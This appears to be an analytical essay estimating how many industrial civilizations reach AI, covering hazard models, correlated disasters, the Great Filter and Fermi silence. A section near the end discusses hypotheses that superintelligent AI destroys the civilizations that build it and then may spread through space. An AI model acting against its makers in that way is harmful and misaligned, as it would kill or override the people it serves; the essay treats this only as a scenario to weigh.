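Shared ignorance also affects how we should extend a forecast. A comment on the post *existential risk modelling with continuous time markov* points out that an estimate like Ord's one in six for the next century already includes uncertainty about the underlying rate, so repeating it for each later century exaggerates the danger to anyone who has survived so far. Suppose the one in six reflects an even chance that the risk per century is either zero or one in three. The chance of surviving 250 years is then 68 percent, compared with 63 percent if the risk is known to be one in six. Over 1,000 years, it is 51 percent, compared with 16 percent. The correction is therefore small for an interval like Earth's, though large for the distant future.

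Uncertainty about how risk changes over time may matter more than uncertainty about any one rate. Sepulveda-Jimenez compared several models of the chance that human civilization suffers an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years. The median estimate ranged from about 1 percent to about 49 percent, almost entirely because of the choice of model. Even if all of the 49 percent risk came before AI, a slim majority of civilizations facing it would still reach AI, but this estimate excludes recoverable collapses.

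### Dangers that affect each other

Suppose a civilization has a 30 percent chance of a ruinous nuclear war before AI and a 30 percent chance of a ruinous pandemic. If the two are independent, it has a 49 percent chance of escaping both. In general, if the dangers have probabilities a and b,

chance of escaping both = 1 − a − b + (chance of both).

With a and b fixed, more civilizations survive if both dangers would tend to strike the same ones. The share that escapes is 70 percent if the dangers always strike the same civilizations and 40 percent if they never do. Overlap raises survival because a civilization that would lose its industry to one danger can't lose it again to the other. Some positive correlation seems likely, since a quarrelsome species would probably misuse both technologies.

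Correlation has the opposite effect when survival depends on a backup. Suppose two continents could each sustain industry and science without the other, and each has a 30 percent chance of collapse. Both collapse in 9 percent of cases if the collapses are independent, but in 30 percent if the continents always fall together. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example of both effects from computer security. Two steps in a task each failed about 5 percent of the time, and their failures tended to coincide. Compared with independent failures, this made it 15 percent less likely that at least one step would fail, but 6.7 times as likely that both would.

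These examples keep the probability of each danger fixed. If one disaster makes another more likely, the total risk can rise. Suppose a civilization has a 20 percent chance of a limited nuclear war that its industry would survive. Without such a war, it has a 10 percent chance of a pandemic that ends industry. If the war raises that chance to 50 percent by destroying laboratories and hospitals, the overall chance of collapse is 0.8 × 10 percent plus 0.2 × 50 percent, or 18 percent. Someone who assumed a peaceful world would estimate only 10 percent. But if the pandemic estimate already included outbreaks that follow wars, adding the war's effect would count the same danger twice.

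Only a disaster that industry survives can add to the risk in this way. If the war had already ended industry everywhere, a later pandemic might prevent recovery, but it couldn't cause the first collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how partial failures could spread: damaged infrastructure interrupts communication, which makes it harder to coordinate, while economic losses limit repairs. The entry *compound existential risk* gives the example of climate change increasing international tensions and triggering an AI race. Such a race could lower the share of civilizations that reach AI by ending in war, or raise it by producing AI sooner.

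The timing of disasters matters too. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* notes that a population still recovering from one disaster is vulnerable to smaller ones, and that ecologists generally find clustered bad conditions more dangerous than scattered ones because they can last longer than recovery takes. Suppose major disasters strike at a rate of 1 percent a year, and a civilization needs 20 years to recover from each. It collapses only if another strikes before it recovers. If the disasters are independent, it has a 69 percent chance of surviving 250 years. If each disaster doubles the risk of another until the civilization has recovered, the chance falls to about 50 percent.

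### Fast and dangerous civilizations

A competitive species might develop quickly and also fight often, because rivalry drives both. This differs from the earlier question of whether speeding up makes a given civilization more dangerous, since slowing down a quarrelsome species wouldn't necessarily make it peaceful. But if fast civilizations are usually the dangerous ones, the benefit of a short interval could disappear.

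Forgan (2008), in *A Numerical Testbed for Hypotheses of Extraterrestrial Life and Intelligence*, explored a related idea called the "tortoise and hare" hypothesis. In a simulated Galaxy, life passes through about six stages, each lasting about 800 million years on average, before it produces a technological civilization. The chance that the civilization then destroys itself is

P = τ₀ / τ,

where τ is the time its evolution took and τ₀ is the shortest time it could have taken. A species that evolved at the greatest possible speed is certain to destroy itself, while one that took twice as long has a 50 percent chance. For humans, the formula gives about 80 percent. Over 100 simulations, 1.38 civilizations destroyed themselves for every one that survived. In Forgan's other scenarios, which set the chance of self-destruction at 50 percent, the ratio was about one to one.

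The result is not evidence that fast species are more dangerous, because Forgan built that assumption into the formula. Speed in the model also refers to biological evolution over billions of years, and a species that evolved slowly could still industrialize quickly. Even civilizations that destroy themselves would usually have time to build AI first, because the dangerous phase lasts about 250,000 years on average and self-destruction is equally likely at any point in it. A civilization with an 80 percent chance of destroying itself would have about a 0.1 percent chance of doing so in the first 250 years.

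The hypothesis becomes a serious objection if it applies to the interval between industrialization and AI. Suppose the shortest possible interval is 100 years, and Forgan's formula gives the chance of self-destruction before AI. Then 20 percent of civilizations survive an interval of 125 years, 60 percent survive 250 years, and 80 percent survive 500 years. If there is also a separate collapse risk of 0.2 percent a year, these shares fall to 16, 36 and 29 percent. Of the three groups, the fastest civilizations are then the least likely to reach AI, and those that take 250 years are the most likely.

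When speed and danger are less closely linked, the effect on how many civilizations reach AI is harder to predict. Suppose half of civilizations take 125 years to reach AI and half take 500, while half face a collapse risk of 0.1 percent a year and half face 0.4 percent. The share that reach AI depends on which civilizations face the higher risk.

| Who faces the higher risk | Fast civilizations that reach AI | Slow civilizations that reach AI | All civilizations that reach AI |
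|---|---|---|---|
| All the slow ones | 88% | 14% | 51% |
| Half of each group | 74% | 37% | 56% |
| All the fast ones | 61% | 61% | 61% |

If the fast civilizations are the dangerous ones, they are no more likely to reach AI than the slow ones, because they develop four times as fast but face four times the yearly risk. More civilizations reach AI overall than if speed and risk were unrelated, because the high yearly risk destroys fewer of them when it lasts only 125 years. This gain disappears at higher risks. With yearly risks of 0.2 and 0.8 percent, 40 percent of civilizations reach AI if the fast ones are safer, 38 percent if speed and risk are unrelated, and 37 percent if the fast ones are more dangerous.

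A short interval is a bad sign only if yearly risk rises by a larger factor than speed does, as with a single civilization that changes its pace. In the last row of the table, if the fast civilizations faced a yearly risk of 1 percent instead of 0.4 percent, only 29 percent of them would reach AI, and the total share reaching AI would fall to 45 percent. Earth's interval of about 250 years would then be a reason to worry about our own risk if most other civilizations took longer.

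The risk of collapse could also rise sharply just before AI, even in civilizations that had been fairly safe until then. A country might attack a rival to stop it from building AI first, or use narrower AI systems to design new weapons. At a collapse risk of 0.5 percent a year, a civilization has a 67 percent chance of surviving 80 years. An additional 25 percent risk of collapse during these last steps would be enough to lower its overall chance of reaching AI to one half.

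This would probably stop civilizations in general only if the danger came from the pursuit of AI itself. A weapon that comes just before AI on Earth might come long after it elsewhere, but competing powers in any civilization could race to build AI. A species with a single government, or one whose rival groups trusted each other, might avoid such a race.

A race may also bring AI sooner, which reduces exposure to other dangers. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* notes that the timing of a risky transition matters if the size of the risk depends on when it happens, for example because of the order in which technologies arrive. At a background risk of 0.2 percent a year, cutting the interval from 250 years to 125 reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.25. That benefit is gone if the race adds a 22 percent chance of collapse. A race can save much less time for a civilization as close to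 AI as ours. With a background risk of 0.5 percent a year, a race that brings AI ten years sooner lowers the chance of reaching AI if it adds more than about a 5 percent chance of a war that ends industry.

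## Whether the silence of the sky points to early collapse

Astronomers have never found a sign of another civilization, and one explanation is that civilizations ruin themselves before anyone can notice them. If nearly all of them did so before building AI, the claim that most reach AI would be false. The absence of signs is our only evidence about other civilizations, but it is weak evidence about what happens in the few centuries after industrialization.

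### The Great Filter

In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson argues that our descendants have a real chance of settling other stars within a million years and visibly changing them, for example by surrounding them with solar collectors. Yet none of the billion trillion stars in our past universe seems to have produced such an expansion. Something must stop almost all dead matter from becoming a lasting, expanding civilization, and Hanson calls this obstacle the Great Filter.

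Hanson's path to such a civilization runs from a suitable star system through self-copying molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life and tool-using animals with big brains to our present stage, and then to expansion across the stars. At least one of these steps must be extremely unlikely. Collapse before AI would come between the last two stages, but so would anything that stops a civilization after it builds AI.

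Hanson thinks most of the filter probably lies in biology. In his example, eleven steps have an average success rate of 1 percent, for a combined chance of one in 10²². Only one of those steps is a civilization avoiding destroying itself soon. If just 1 percent of civilizations survived until AI, the claim that most of them reach it would be false. But Hanson's figure also covers disasters after AI and permanent bans on colonization, so we can't infer from it how many civilizations fail before AI.

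### How deadly the years before AI would have to be

The survival formula gives the cumulative hazard H needed for a filter of any given strength. If one civilization in a million survives, e^(−H) is 0.000001, so H is about 13.8.

| Share that reach AI | Cumulative hazard H | Yearly hazard over 250 years | Yearly hazard over 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 0.69 | 0.28% | 0.87% |
| One in a hundred | 4.6 | 1.8% | 5.8% |
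| One in a million | 13.8 | 5.5% | 17% |
| One in a billion trillion | 48.4 | 19% | 60% |

(At the highest rates, the chance of collapse within a year is noticeably below the hazard rate. A hazard rate of 60 percent gives a 45 percent chance, because the danger acts throughout the year on a shrinking number of survivors.)

At 5.5 percent a year, half of all civilizations would collapse within 13 years, and at 17 percent, within about four. Even Sotos's pessimistic model gives human civilization a median survival time of decades to centuries. At 17 percent a year, our chance of lasting from 1945 to 2026 would have been about one in a million. This suggests that our own risk has been lower, though some people doubt that survivors can learn anything from their own survival.

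Sotos obtains a filter of one in 10²⁴, matching his figure for the number of stars in the visible universe, without such extreme yearly risks because he allows much more time. Half of the remaining civilizations fail in each median lifetime, so only one in 10²⁴ is left after 80 median lifetimes. With a median of 700 years, that takes 56,000 years, and most civilizations would have built AI long before then. For 80 halvings to fit into 250 years, the median lifetime would have to be about three years.

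A filter can be strong even in a short interval if civilizations must take steps that nearly always destroy them. If six steps each destroyed nine civilizations in ten, only one in a million would survive them all, however quickly the steps came. Bostrom, in a passage Sotos quotes, says a technology can be the filter only if virtually every advanced civilization discovers it and the discovery almost always leads to disaster. Nuclear weapons may meet the first condition, but we have survived 81 years with them, which makes the second hard to believe.

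The collapse must also be permanent. Centauri Dreams' *The 'Great Filter' Tackles Fermi* (2008) reports Bostrom's point that Europe eventually rebuilt after the fall of Rome, and that a thousand years means little to a civilization that might last for millions. If nine out of ten collapsed civilizations get another attempt, each attempt must have only a one-in-ten-million chance of success for one civilization in a million to eventually reach AI. That requires a 6.4 percent risk of collapse each year for 250 years.

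Hanson considers it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million at our stage avoids war or ecological disaster. Even this would leave most of the filter unexplained, since something else would still have to stop all but one in 10¹⁵.

### What the silence adds

A filter before AI could still be part of the explanation for the silence, so the silence might be some evidence of early collapse. If an average of n industrial civilizations arise close enough for us to notice, and each has a probability q of reaching AI and then expanding visibly, the chance that we see nothing is e^(−nq).

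If n is 0.01, we would almost certainly see nothing whether q is 60 percent or 5 percent. If n is 10, the chance of seeing nothing is 0.25 percent when q is 60 percent and 61 percent when q is 5 percent, so the silence strongly favours the lower figure. If n is a million, neither figure is consistent with the silence, and q must be around one in a million or less.

Nobody knows n to within many orders of magnitude. If every order of magnitude from one in ten billion to a million is equally likely, the average chance of silence is 62 percent when q is 60 percent and 69 percent when q is 5 percent, so silence is only 1.1 times as likely at the lower figure. Even if q is one in a million, silence is only 1.6 times as likely as when q is 60 percent. We therefore learn from the silence mostly that industrial civilizations are probably rare, and little about whether they die young. *Autonomous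 AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) cites a similar argument by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who think our uncertainty about biology makes it plausible that we are alone.

Life on Earth passed the biological steps in a few billion years, but they may still have been hard. Hanson compares them to five locks that a burglar has an hour to pick by trial and error. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where the burglar opens all five in time, the last two take about a quarter of an hour each, although one is ten times as hard as the other. Similarly, observers on a planet where every step succeeded can't tell from the timing how unlikely the hardest steps were.

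*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) disputes that model, and with it the basis for the Great Filter. It also explains that, by the filter's logic, ancient life on Mars would rule out many candidates for an early filter and make a filter in our future more likely. *sia doomsday the filter is ahead* reaches a similar conclusion from a disputed rule about observer selection, because possible worlds with a late filter contain more civilizations at our stage. But a filter in our future could still come after AI.

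### A limit on lifespans

Rahvar and Rouhani use the silence to limit how long technological civilizations last. They assume that the Galaxy has about a million Earth-like planets, and that each produces one technological civilization during the five billion years in which it can support life. If a civilization lasts L years, the average number alive at any time is

N = 1,000,000 × L / 5,000,000,000 = L / 5,000.

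They infer from our lack of contact that N is at most one, which limits the typical lifespan to about 5,000 years.

This limit depends heavily on optimistic assumptions. Rahvar and Rouhani consider 100,000 to ten million Earth-like planets plausible, which would put the limit anywhere from 50,000 years down to 500. If only one planet in a thousand produces a civilization, a million planets give a limit of five million years. Requiring N to be at most one is also rather strict. If the Galaxy had one other civilization on average, there would still be a 37 percent chance of none at any given time.

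Rahvar and Rouhani stress that their result is a constraint, not a prediction. They add that lifespans between 5,000 and 100,000 years are also consistent with the silence, because two civilizations could exist at the same time without lasting long enough to find each other.

We can infer little about the first 250 years even from a 5,000-year limit on the average lifespan of civilizations. If civilizations face a constant risk of collapse and last 5,000 years on average, 95 percent of them survive the first 250 years. If they last 500 years on average, the harshest limit, 61 percent do. But the average would also be 5,000 years if 95 percent of civilizations collapsed after 100 years and the rest lasted 98,100.

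### AI as the filter

Garrett proposed in 2024 that AI itself is the filter. He assumes that other technical civilizations arise and that AI develops naturally in each. AI can advance within decades because it is mostly a problem of computation, while self-sustaining settlements on other planets may take centuries. A civilization therefore reaches superintelligence while all its members still live on one planet, where a single disaster, such as an engineered virus, can kill them all. Mark Bailey of the National Intelligence University also proposed superhuman AI as the filter, according to Futurism's *Filter This*.

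Garrett's estimate that civilizations last 100 to 200 years fits the silence if life and intelligence are common. With optimistic values in the Drake equation, the Galaxy contains about 0.01 × L communicating civilizations, where L is their average lifetime in years, so his estimate gives only one or two. But he acknowledges that biologists suggest much lower values for the chance that a suitable planet produces a technical civilization. If that chance is one in a million instead of Garrett's one in ten, civilizations could last ten million years and the Galaxy would still contain only one on average.

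Garrett's proposal also presupposes that most civilizations reach AI, except in his scenario where narrower military AI starts a nuclear war. If the sky is silent because superintelligence destroys the civilizations that build it, then nearly all of them must have built it, and the silence is no evidence that they collapsed beforehand.

A common objection is that a destructive AI should itself be visible. Gregory Lewis raised it in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015), and Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) applies it to Garrett's proposal. Machines that replaced their makers could explore their planetary system and beyond, and astronomers should be able to detect their activity. Garrett himself says machine civilizations would be especially well suited to space and might spread throughout the Galaxy. For AI to be the filter, it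 must nearly always destroy its makers and then either die out or not spread.

Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio suggested in Scientific American in 2024 that machines might well not spread through space. They argue that machine intelligence "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all" because natural selection will not shape it. Craig Walton, an earth scientist, replies in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* that selection acts on anything that copies itself with variations. Machines spread over many light years could not keep all their copies identical, so the varieties that expanded most would come to dominate. Walton also finds it odd that an AI aggressive enough to kill its makers would then not try to expand.

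An AI with no goal of expanding could still kill its makers. If it did so by accident before it could run power stations and chip factories alone, it would soon stop working too. One civilization could plausibly end this way, but this is a poor explanation for why all of them would. If a million civilizations built deadly AI and only one in a thousand of those AIs survived and spread, a thousand machine civilizations would be expanding through space.

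### Whether the filter comes before AI

Stuart Armstrong's post *the great filter is early or ai is hard* (2014) uses this objection to argue that either the filter is behind us or AI is hard. A civilization with AI could easily colonize the universe, so the filter must come before AI. If AI is easy, we might already have built it or be about to. We would then have passed nearly all the dangers that come before AI, so the filter must be behind us.

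AI looks much easier to build in 2026 than it did in 2014, so by this argument the filter is probably early. This supports the claim that most industrial civilizations reach AI, because an early filter acts before civilizations industrialize.

The weakest step in the argument is inferring a lack of AI from a lack of colonization. Ivliev argues that expansion becomes hard to resist only when AI can run and extend industry in space without help from home. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light would then need only about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy. Such probes could cross the Galaxy in ten million years, about a thousandth of its age. Even if most civilizations stayed at home, some would want distant backups of their knowledge and biology. Ivliev therefore places the filter before this stage, which he guesses is 50 to 200 years away for humans. But a civilization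 that fails during those years may already have reached AI.

Expansion might also be hard to see. Ivliev expects small, quiet probes that produce little waste heat, and few people have searched the Solar System for them. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) reports that infrared searches have found no Dyson spheres, which are swarms of structures that capture most of a star's light. This is evidence against huge energy projects but not against quiet probes. *SETI's blind spot* suggests that we may also miss civilizations because they are detectable only briefly. Powerful narrowband broadcasts dominated Earth's own radio emissions only from about 1930 to 1990. If advanced civilizations are this hard to notice, many could have reached AI without our knowing.

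One reader of Armstrong's post raised a third possibility, that AI is fairly easy to build but civilizations collapse just before they build it. The reader thought this a little unlikely because civilizations develop technologies in different orders, so a weapon would be a strong filter only if it always came directly before superintelligence. This objection doesn't apply to a race to build AI, which always comes just before AI.

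Early collapse would have to be an extraordinarily deadly filter to explain the silence of the sky. If AI is 14 years away and only one civilization in a million survives the wait, the chance of collapse is 63 percent in each of those years. A much weaker filter, such as a race that ruined nine in ten civilizations, would be enough to make most of them fail, but it would account for only one of the 21 factors of ten needed to explain why none of a billion trillion stars shows signs of an expanding civilization.
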